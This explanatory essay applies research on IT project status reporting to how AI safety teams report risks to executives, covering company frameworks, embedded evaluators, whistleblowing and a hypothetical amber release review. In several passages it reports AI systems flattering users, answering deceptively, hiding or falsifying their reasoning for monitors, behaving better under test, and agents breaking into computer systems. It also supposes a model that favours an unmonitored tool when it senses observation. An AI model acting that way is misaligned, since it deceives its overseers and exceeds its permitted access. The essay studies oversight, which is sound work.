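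At OpenAI, the main channel is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. The group can recommend anything from approving a release to running more tests or adding stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

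It is less clear who now does the testing. Goryachev (2026), a commentator, summarizes a Financial Times report from August in *OpenAI's IPO Push Dissolved Its Catastrophic-Risk Safety Team*. According to that summary, OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, which tested whether models could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack, and moved the work to other groups. The advisory group may still receive the same results. But if the testers now work for a product manager, for example, they might have more reason to worry about delaying a product.

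The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines critical capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. If a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A corporate governance body must find the safety case adequate before the model's general release. The framework is less specific than Anthropic's policy about who makes that decision.

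### Thresholds instead of colours

None of the three companies is publicly known to use red, amber and green for its safety reports. OpenAI came closest with its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, under which it rated each kind of risk as low, medium, high or critical. It now uses two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, so it needs adequate safeguards before release. A model with Critical capability could open new ones, so it also needs safeguards during development.

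These levels show what the company has to do, much as the American oversight board's colours did. But a model just below High gets the same result as one far below it, so executives need the written assessment to know how close the model came.

Anthropic's reports on its safety projects look more like ordinary project reporting. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists a written status and a target date for each archived goal, and may add how confident Anthropic is of succeeding. One goal from February 2026 was to build an internal method for getting around Anthropic's own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to work at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to find such weaknesses. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of finishing by January 2027 and declared the goal complete in October 2026.

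Anthropic assesses its own work here, but it keeps the original wording of goals that it completes or substantially changes, so readers can check whether it has made a goal easier. Such checks were harder for the Social Security Administration's IT projects because the agency reset their planned costs and dates every year.

The weakness of a yes-or-no threshold became clear in August 2026. Anthropic could reach its threshold for automated AI research if AI capabilities improved twice as fast as before, plausibly because AI was doing much of the research. Twice as fast means two years' progress in one, so if the combined effect of more computing power and better methods used to grow ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) a year.

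In its public Risk Report that month, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

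METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version. It calculated from the figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

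The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty. In a separate assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Under Anthropic's policy, executives receive the full Risk Report, so they should have seen this uncertainty, even though the public got the firmer wording.

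In November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had published a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, in which it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about the company's expected progress.

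The difference could determine whether an outside review is compulsory. Anthropic's policy requires one when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses this threshold and the public version leaves out important information. Otherwise, a review is compulsory only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. If only the company's overall progress has met the threshold, Anthropic could argue that no particular model has crossed it, which would leave the decision to the trust.

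### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law.

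The company must tell the employee every month how its investigation is going and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those the employee accuses of wrongdoing. A warning could therefore take up to three months to reach the board, and the company may have released the model by then.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Many ordinary worries about a model fall well below that threshold. Most safety news also reaches executives through routine test results and meetings, which this channel doesn't replace.

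Anthropic's policy offers all staff an anonymous way to report possible breaches of it. They can choose between at least two recipients, including an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. This matters because that officer also approves releases. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports, and prompt notice if Anthropic confirms a breach with a material safety risk. But a tester who thinks a release is dangerous has no breach to report if Anthropic has followed every rule. California's channel would cover that tester if the danger were catastrophic.

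The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety chapter, companies should decide who oversees severe risks and promote a "healthy risk culture". Examples include letting staff challenge decisions and anonymous surveys showing that staff feel comfortable raising concerns. Another example is that staff use internal reporting channels and the company acts on their reports, which covers both the mum effect and the deaf effect. None of these examples is a fixed requirement, so a company could sign the code without running such a survey.

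### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026, METR staff began working inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does. Six people from METR have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Сизов's Ukrainian news story *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks.

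This gives a worried employee someone to tell who doesn't answer to Anthropic's executives. METR also publishes its findings. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can make METR remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data or details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

Removals can still leave the public with very little to check. Before the embedded arrangement began, METR had started an 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study used internal data, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR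 could share its main conclusions freely, but readers mostly have to trust them.

METR's work on an earlier Risk Report is easier to follow. METR (2026) published both its original review of the February report and an updated one, because it expected Anthropic to change the report. An appendix lists the differences between the two reviews, so readers can see whether METR's criticism became milder. Project status reports rarely come with a record of how they were revised.

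Gyges (2026) questioned METR's independence in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing in September that METR had too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. He also quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who are related to, dating or living with its employees, but not those who are friends with them.

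Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside large banks. Unlike bank regulators, who can order a bank to change what it does, METR can only report. Reporting may still be enough to keep executives informed and to make it embarrassing for them to ignore what they learn.

Funding is less of a concern with METR than with some other evaluators. Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which refuses donations from AI companies and their employees, according to the Chinese news report *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (IT之家, 2026). But Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better.

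OpenAI has loosened its terms for outside evaluators this year. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements that let METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire publish independently. OpenAI can still remove confidential information and ask for delays, and each group works within an agreed scope.

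Google has publicly done less. It took part in the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, along with Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and gave METR access to its most capable internal models, but it doesn't appear to have announced evaluators who work inside the company continuously.

### What has happened in practice

The clearest example of executives hearing a warning and going ahead anyway comes from OpenAI. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. It explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model.

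OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, so it had to weigh testers' impressions against favourable numbers. It chose the numbers, and later said this was "the wrong call". It promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when nobody could measure the problem.

A company has little reason to invent a mistake like this, so the basic facts are probably right. But OpenAI's account describes the testers' concern in only a few words. This might be a case of the deaf effect, or the testers might have understated their concern or been unsure.

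The evidence about OpenAI's board is more disputed. Helen Toner, a director who voted to dismiss chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter. She also said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Her account is first-hand, but she had lost a bitter fight with Altman, who returned to his job within days.

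In reply, OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, cited an outside law firm's review, which found that the old board had not dismissed Altman over concerns about product safety. That finding doesn't show whether the directors had received accurate information about safety.

Sworn testimony also shows that one senior person at OpenAI didn't trust the normal reporting route. Ilya Sutskever testified in 2025 that, while he was OpenAI's chief scientist, he sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying. He kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. The memo was mainly about Altman's conduct as a manager, so it is only indirect evidence about how OpenAI handled safety findings.

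In other cases, OpenAI seems to have acted quickly once it knew of a problem. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI shut down a service used for training on 20 July 2026 after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research computers. Some training of the latest models it planned to release stayed paused for two weeks. In August, tests indicated that its Astra model might have advanced hacking abilities, and OpenAI added restrictions. The computing power assigned to models of that class fell by about 59 percent the following week.

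The August example involved a smaller sacrifice than it sounds, because other models received about 17 percent more computing power, which offset most of the cut. In July, OpenAI found out only after the agents had broken in. Even when staff report honestly, executives can't act on a danger that their staff have missed.

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over another incident from July, in which the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot". The state's claim is an allegation. Even if it is true, it doesn't show whether OpenAI's staff raised concerns beforehand or which executives heard them, because a company can miss a foreseeable risk without anyone having warned it.

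The most recent evidence comes from Axios, which reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

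Six days later, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Chief executive Dario Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September, so he may have made the decision for his own reasons rather than because the staff's concerns had reached him. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still describes pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable. Employees who wanted training to stop had therefore not persuaded him, whether or not he had heard them.

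The Axios story also doesn't show how many employees are worried, since "many" isn't a count and people who talk to reporters may be unusually concerned. And it doesn't show that these people kept quiet at work, because they may have told their managers first and been disappointed by the response.

### What employees say about speaking up

There is little direct evidence on whether staff at AI companies feel free to report bad news, and there appears to be no published survey of them comparable to the one of 561 IT project managers. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. Several signed anonymously, which suggests that they feared the consequences, but 13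 self-selected signatories aren't a representative sample of thousands of colleagues.

Some of that fear came from exit agreements. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After Vox reported this, Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares, and the company dropped that threat. Anthropic now promises in its policy that no such agreement will stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

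Companies have also surveyed staff to judge what a model can do. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace a junior researcher within three months, given better tools, and reported that none of them thought so. These employees use the model every day and may notice weaknesses that a benchmark misses. But they know that a yes could bring stricter requirements for a product their company wants to sell. With only 16 responses, a few slanted answers could change the result.

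### When AI models do the reporting

Some of the reporters are now AI models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section for a review of the company's risk assessment by its own model, Claude. A model has no career to protect, but it can still report that it has finished work it hasn't done. In its August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 2.1 percent of the reasoning model's answers in a sample of ordinary ChatGPT use were deceptive in some way, compared with 4.8 percent for its predecessor, o3. Those models are now old, and the figure covers several kinds of deception in ordinary conversations, so it can't show how often current agents exaggerate their results in safety work. Anthropic warns in its policy that once AI can automate much of AI research, models may produce most of the analysis behind a risk assessment and be able to manipulate the evidence. An executive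 could then receive a false green status even if every person in the chain reported honestly.

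## Which findings from IT projects apply to AI safety teams?

The research on IT projects predicts that people will behave differently when they report on their own work than when they report on someone else's. A member of a safety team may do both in the same week. They are reporting on their own work, as a project manager does, when they tell executives whether the safeguards for a new model are ready. Telling executives whether the model is dangerous is more like an IT auditor's job, because other people built the model.

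An AI safety team has much less reason to fear blame for reporting that a model is dangerous than for rating its own safeguards red, which means admitting that it is behind. The danger isn't the team's fault, and finding it may show that the team did its job unusually well. But the team still has to bring bad news to colleagues who want to release the model, so the mum effect and the fear of angering powerful people remain. Some of the IT auditors Keil and Robey interviewed hesitated in a similar position.

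### How safety work differs from an IT project

An IT project manager can compare spending and finished features with a plan. A safety team has its company's own thresholds, but no agreed measure of how safe a model is. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts two prominent AI researchers, Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who believes it is effectively zero. Two honest testers could easily report different status colours from the same test results.

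An IT project also has a launch date, which can expose a false report. If a payroll system can't read the old records, everyone will know on the first payday. A model with a weak safeguard may run for a year before anyone exploits the weakness, and perhaps nobody ever will. If nobody does, the manager who reported green will seem to have been right. Severe outcomes are rare, so companies have few to learn from.

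AI safety testers can be wrong for reasons that programmers seldom face. In the Axios story *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites researchers who say that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for human monitors. Unlike a payroll system, a model may also behave better because somebody is testing it. Status error could therefore account for more of the distortion in safety reports than in IT reports, and reporting bias for less.

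Safety staff are also unusual in that their job is to find problems, and people may listen to them if they leave. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that the companies were "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). But speaking out can be expensive. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that in 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

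Coxon also said that the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. Most IT projects have no rival trying to launch first, although the insurer in the PENSION-VIEW experiment did. If a safety team delays a model by a month, a competitor may take customers, and executives can argue that the competitor's model is less safe.

### The verdicts

Each finding from IT projects depends on a condition, and safety teams meet some of these conditions better than others.

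| Finding from IT projects | Condition | Does it apply to safety teams? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports lean towards optimism | The reporter gains from a green | Likely for safeguards, unknown for dangers |
| Managers soften reports on the way up | Several people can rewrite the report | In part |
| Three colours lose information | The reader decides from the summary | Likely |
| People who feel responsible usually report more | It is unclear whose job reporting is | In part |
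| Fear of blame discourages reporting | The reporter could be at fault | In part, mainly for safeguards |
| Urgency slightly encourages reporting | Time to fix the fault is running out | Unknown |
| A climate of silence discourages reporting | Staff expect speaking up to be useless or dangerous | Likely, at least in some teams |
| Executives ignore bad news they receive | They doubt the messenger or have much to lose by stopping | Likely |
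| Scrutiny breeds distrust and evasion | Others use disclosures against the people who make them | In part |

These conclusions rely on indirect evidence, because nobody appears to have published a study comparing what safety staff believed with what they reported. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, and Coventry University have developed an anonymous survey for staff at six leading AI companies. It asks about barriers to speaking up and how companies handle concerns, but AIWI doesn't appear to have published results yet.

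### Which way reports lean

Snow and colleagues estimated that managers of high-risk IT projects slant their status reports towards good news twice as often as towards bad news. An AI safety manager who promised a working filter by March has much the same reasons to report its status as green in February, even if the work is behind.

A team that reports on a model's dangers has mixed incentives. A frightening result can bring a tester attention or a bigger budget, and Homeland Security officials suspected project staff of inflating risk scores to get attention. But the result would also delay the company's product, and the tester may own shares in the company.

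A project manager who exaggerates makes the project look healthier, but a company that exaggerates its model's abilities makes the model look both more valuable to customers and more dangerous. A company might therefore overstate a model's abilities in an advertisement and understate them when deciding whether the model has crossed a safety threshold. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, describes a Movchan Agency survey in which nearly one in four AI workers said their company overstated AI's capabilities.

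### What gets lost on the way up

A report can become more optimistic in stages only if several people handle it between the tester and the chief executive. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) points out that senior managers make the major decisions about risk, while people several levels below them create and notice the risks. Managers in between could therefore soften a safety finding, but how often they do is unknown. Anthropic's policy limits the problem by sending colleagues' comments to the chief executive along with the Risk Report.

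Less formal decisions may be more exposed to the mum effect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that companies have become more open about how they decide to release a model, but that far less is known about how they decide to use one internally. A tester's worry about an internal model might reach the chief executive in a direct message or pass through four managers first.

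Information can also get lost without anyone softening it. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply research on the Challenger space shuttle disaster and other accidents to AI companies. They describe "structural secrecy", where the ordinary division of work between teams keeps safety information from the people who could act on it. As evidence that this happens at AI companies, they cite safety researchers who quit and publicly accused their employers of putting products first. Those resignations show that the researchers disagreed with the decisions, but not that information failed to reach executives, who may have heard every objection and rejected it.

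Short scales lose information regardless of anyone's motives, so this should happen at any company that reduces a finding to a few categories. With a yes-or-no threshold, for example, testers would report the same result for a model they think has a 5 percent chance of having crossed it as for one they think has a 45 percent chance.

### Duty, blame and deadlines

In most of the IT experiments, people who felt responsible for reporting a fault were more willing to do so. This matters more for dangers that nobody was assigned to look for, because a tester assigned to measure a model's hacking skills already knows that executives expect a report. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* notes that staff may discover new risks by accident. An engineer who sees a model behave strangely while fixing an unrelated problem may assume, like the testers in the payroll example, that someone else will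 report it.

The engineer may also not know where to report it. The campaign statement *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* describes interviews with current and former insiders, many of whom didn't know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure.

A strong sense of responsibility might delay reports of faults in a team's own safeguards. Petter and colleagues found that people who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell a superior, perhaps because they wanted to solve the problem first. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) cites research by Anita Tucker and Amy Edmondson, who found that front-line staff can get work moving again without fixing the underlying cause. A safety engineer who blocks harmful prompts one by one could keep test scores high without telling anyone that the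 filter's design is failing.

The students in Park's study were more willing to report a defect if they could show that someone else had caused it. If safety staff are similar, they should be more willing to report a danger in another team's model than a flaw in their own filter, though nobody seems to have tested this. Reporting the model could still bring them some blame. If testers find a danger a week before release, executives may ask why they didn't find it a month earlier.

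The finding on urgency is harder to apply. In Park's experiment, urgency gave the students a reason to speak up because little time was left to repair the system. At an AI company, the urgency often comes from a competitor, so staff have a reason not to delay the release. Barkett and colleagues argue that this kind of pressure reverses the burden of proof. NASA once had to prove that a shuttle was safe to fly, but by the time of Challenger, engineers who wanted to stop a launch had to prove that it was unsafe.

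The burden of proof could strongly affect what testers report. Suppose a tester is halfway through an experiment and the results look worrying but inconclusive. If the company must show that the model is safe, those results are enough to delay the release, so the tester has good reason to report them. If the tester must show that the model is dangerous, the tester may be tempted to finish the experiment before reporting anything, and the company may release the model in the meantime.

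### Is there a climate of silence?

In the Movchan survey, 82 percent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54 percent had done so more than once. Asked why, 42 percent mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 percent mentioned fear of losing equity.

This is weak evidence about safety teams. The respondents were AI workers in general, and someone who once kept quiet about an inaccurate chatbot counts the same as someone who hid a dangerous test result. Many people in any industry could probably remember a meeting where they held back. Still, the reasons the respondents gave are specific to the field. There are only a few leading AI companies, so a bad reputation at one could follow a researcher to the others.

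One insider interviewed in *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* expected official reports to bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". That expectation would be enough to create a climate of silence, since in Park and Keil's experiment merely expecting a bad reaction made students less willing to report.

Dismissals can create that expectation regardless of the reason. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" over sensitive information. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that how the company had communicated about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement there. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not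 about safety concerns or speaking out".

Other employees have to guess which side is right, and a cautious one may keep quiet in case the researchers are. Sayidali and colleagues describe an earlier case, in which OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes. Sayidali and colleagues argue that employees take a message from such a case precisely because almost no one can prove retaliation.

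Some companies look better when judged by their written policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Anthropic 90 percent for its speak-up culture, citing its promises to allow anonymous reports and protect people who make them. But the score is based on promises that staff may not believe. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that public documents and interviews with senior executives give a reviewer no insight into safety culture or what staff experience.

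A climate of silence can also be limited to certain teams. One manager may thank people for bad news while another punishes them for it, so a single figure for a whole company could hide the teams with the worst problem.

### Would executives listen?

Safety teams have one advantage over the programmers in the IT research. Executives take bad news more seriously from someone whose job is to report it, and reporting danger is part of a safety team's job.

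AI safety teams may find it harder than IT auditors to keep their credibility. An auditor who says a system won't be ready is proved right or wrong on launch day. But when a safety team accurately warns of a 5 percent risk, the warning will look like a false alarm 19 times out of 20, and executives who remember those 19 may come to see the team as crying wolf.

Executives also have a lot to lose by stopping. OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, even though some testers were uneasy about it. Several employees of leading AI companies told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were. These employees could be right, but like the auditors Keil interviewed, they are describing decisions they disagreed with, and they may not know what else the executives had to consider.

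Barkett and colleagues examine the Challenger disaster, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. They argue that in all three cases, people raised concerns through the proper channels and managers followed procedure in overruling them. This describes Challenger well, since engineers argued against the launch the night before. It fits Three Mile Island less well because, by their own account, important information never reached the people with the authority to act on it. They acknowledge that three chosen disasters can't show how often such organisations fail.

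A company can make itself less likely to ignore warnings by deciding in advance how it will respond to them. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), what matters is whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat a particular concern as decisive, so that nobody has to argue for it again each time. AI companies' thresholds are agreements of this kind, which most IT auditors don't have. But thresholds help only with dangers that someone foresaw and can measure. The testers who disliked the GPT-4o update, for example, had no test or threshold to cite.

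For other concerns, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a dissent channel in which every concern raised must be resolved. Barkett and colleagues similarly want managers to answer safety objections in writing. Executives could still overrule an objection, but they could not leave it unanswered.

### Scrutiny from inside and outside

The cycle of distrust that Keil and colleagues saw in a US state's audits could also start inside an AI company if a product team expects safety testers to block its release and so answers only the exact questions the testers ask. There seems to be no research on whether this happens.

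There is a little more evidence on outside evaluators. Korbak, who had dealt with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by supporters of AI whistleblowers, Balesni said he was told the company no longer trusted him because he "was speaking too much to third party safety organizations". OpenAI maintains that the researchers broke clear rules on sensitive information. If other employees believe the researchers, they may answer evaluators as guardedly as the state's managers answered auditors, even if OpenAI wants them to be open.

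The evaluators have less power than the state's board, which could cut off a project's money. This makes them less frightening but also easier to ignore. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators could take a serious finding first to a designated senior employee, then to an independent oversight body and, in exceptional cases, to the government. It also says the outside steps may be hard to establish while companies take part voluntarily. If evaluators gained that power, staff might become more guarded with them.

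Most outside checks would also miss a softened report. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), these checks mainly cover narrow technical questions, and there is little evidence that they assess whether a company's own controls work. An evaluator can accurately measure a model's hacking skills without learning what the chief executive was told about them.

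Written records are a possible solution, but they affect the team's two roles differently. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* warns that people may disclose fewer failures if an organisation keeps a permanent record that can be traced to them. That is a risk when a safety engineer has to admit that a safeguard failed. But a tester who objects to a release may welcome a record, because it proves the warning existed and makes the warning harder for a manager to reword.

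### One amber line

These problems can combine in a release review. In a hypothetical example, a company plans to release a model on Monday and, unlike the real companies, uses red, amber and green for its safety reports. Five teams send their results to the head of safety, who writes one line for the chief executive.

| Team | What it found | Its rating |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests | In two days, the model broke into 3 of 20 practice networks | Amber |
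| Biology safeguards | The filter stops 96 percent of dangerous requests, against a target of 99 | Green |
| Monitoring | The monitoring program can't see one of the model's five tools | Amber |
| Behaviour tests | The model seems to recognise some tests, and behaves better in them | Amber |
| Security | Nobody has found a way to steal the model | Green |

The head of safety writes: "Safety: amber. Some issues remain, and the teams are working on them." Every word is true.

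The hacking team's report contains a status error. The testers are honest, but they had only two days and don't know what they missed. With two weeks, the model would have broken into nine networks, and the team would have reported red.

The biology team's status report is an example of reporting bias. The team's manager knows that the filter lets through four times as many dangerous requests as the target allows, but she reports green because she expects to fix it over the weekend. If she does, nobody will learn that she reported green too early.

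Combining the five reports into one also hides how one team's finding can increase the risk that another team found. Suppose the model has a 10 percent chance of attempting one serious break-in during its first year, and the monitoring program can't see one of its five tools. If the model picks a tool at random, the chance of an undetected break-in is 2 percent. But the behaviour team has found that the model can sometimes tell when people are watching. If that leads it to use the unmonitored tool 80 percent of the time, the chance rises to 8 percent.

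No team has that number, because the monitoring team doesn't study the model's behaviour and the behaviour team doesn't know about the hidden tool. Two amber ratings may together justify a red, but the head of safety sees only two moderate problems that different people are fixing. Barkett and colleagues recommend a "pre-mortem", in which staff describe a plausible chain of decisions leading to the release's failure. This might bring the two findings together, since staff would have to connect events rather than rate their own part.

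Deafness can occur when the line reaches the chief executive. He approves this release because the last five were also amber and nothing serious happened. That record should reassure him very little. Suppose he first thought it equally likely that an amber release carries a 1 percent or a 5 percent risk of a serious incident. Five releases in a row without one would happen 95 percent of the time at the lower risk and 77 percent at the higher. His confidence that the risk is the lower one should therefore rise only from 50 to 55 percent.

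He might instead ask for the details, learn about the hidden tool and release the model anyway because a rival is launching on Tuesday. In that case, he would have heard the warning and overruled it.

### Do safety staff exaggerate?

Safety staff may report too much bad news, whereas the comparison with IT projects assumes that the main danger is too little. People who worry about AI are probably more likely to apply for a job making it safe, and AI researchers as a whole seem less alarmed. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey of nearly 4,000 researchers, most of whom worried more about everyday problems in how people use AI than about apocalypse. But a list of concerns doesn't show how likely they thought a catastrophe was, and a safety team that tests for hacking or biological weapons is studying dangers well short of extinction.

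Status error and reporting bias can also partly cancel out. Suppose the true chance of a serious incident is 2 percent, but a worried tester believes it is 20 percent and reports 10 percent to avoid annoying her manager. The mum effect has made her report more accurate. If the company persuaded her to be completely candid, its executives would get a less accurate estimate.

Candour would still help, because the executives could ask why she believes 20 percent and might find the mistake. They can't correct an estimate that she has already adjusted in private. Worried people also leave safety teams as well as join them. Some of the most worried, such as Coxon, have left, so the people who remain may be less worried than those who first took the job.

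### Open dissent

Unlike the project staff in the IT studies, safety researchers often criticise their employers in public. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon's warning. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, treated the support of key staff still at the company as what was new about Coxon's resignation. More than two dozen sources spoke to Mills. If so many people are speaking up, executives' failure to respond may matter more than staff silence.

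Evidence from whistleblowers in other industries supports the same conclusion. Three quarters of the people who received awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission for reporting wrongdoing had first tried to raise the matter inside their organisation, according to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*. This figure can't show how many people stayed silent, because those who never told anyone don't receive awards. AIWI also counted sixteen cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists.

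The chief executives don't seem ignorant of the general danger either. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that heads of leading AI companies themselves called for a slowdown in the days after Coxon's resignation. An executive who accepts the warnings but carries on because competitors would do the same won't change course just because staff become more candid.

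Still, saying that AI is dangerous is very different from saying that a colleague's filter won't be ready by Monday. The danger of AI may be an ordinary topic in a company whose chief executive shares the concern. Reporting that the filter is late embarrasses the colleague and may delay a product, and it is closer to the news that people withheld in the IT studies. Public dissent is therefore good evidence that safety staff aren't silent about the industry's direction, but it gives little reason to trust a green status report on the filter.
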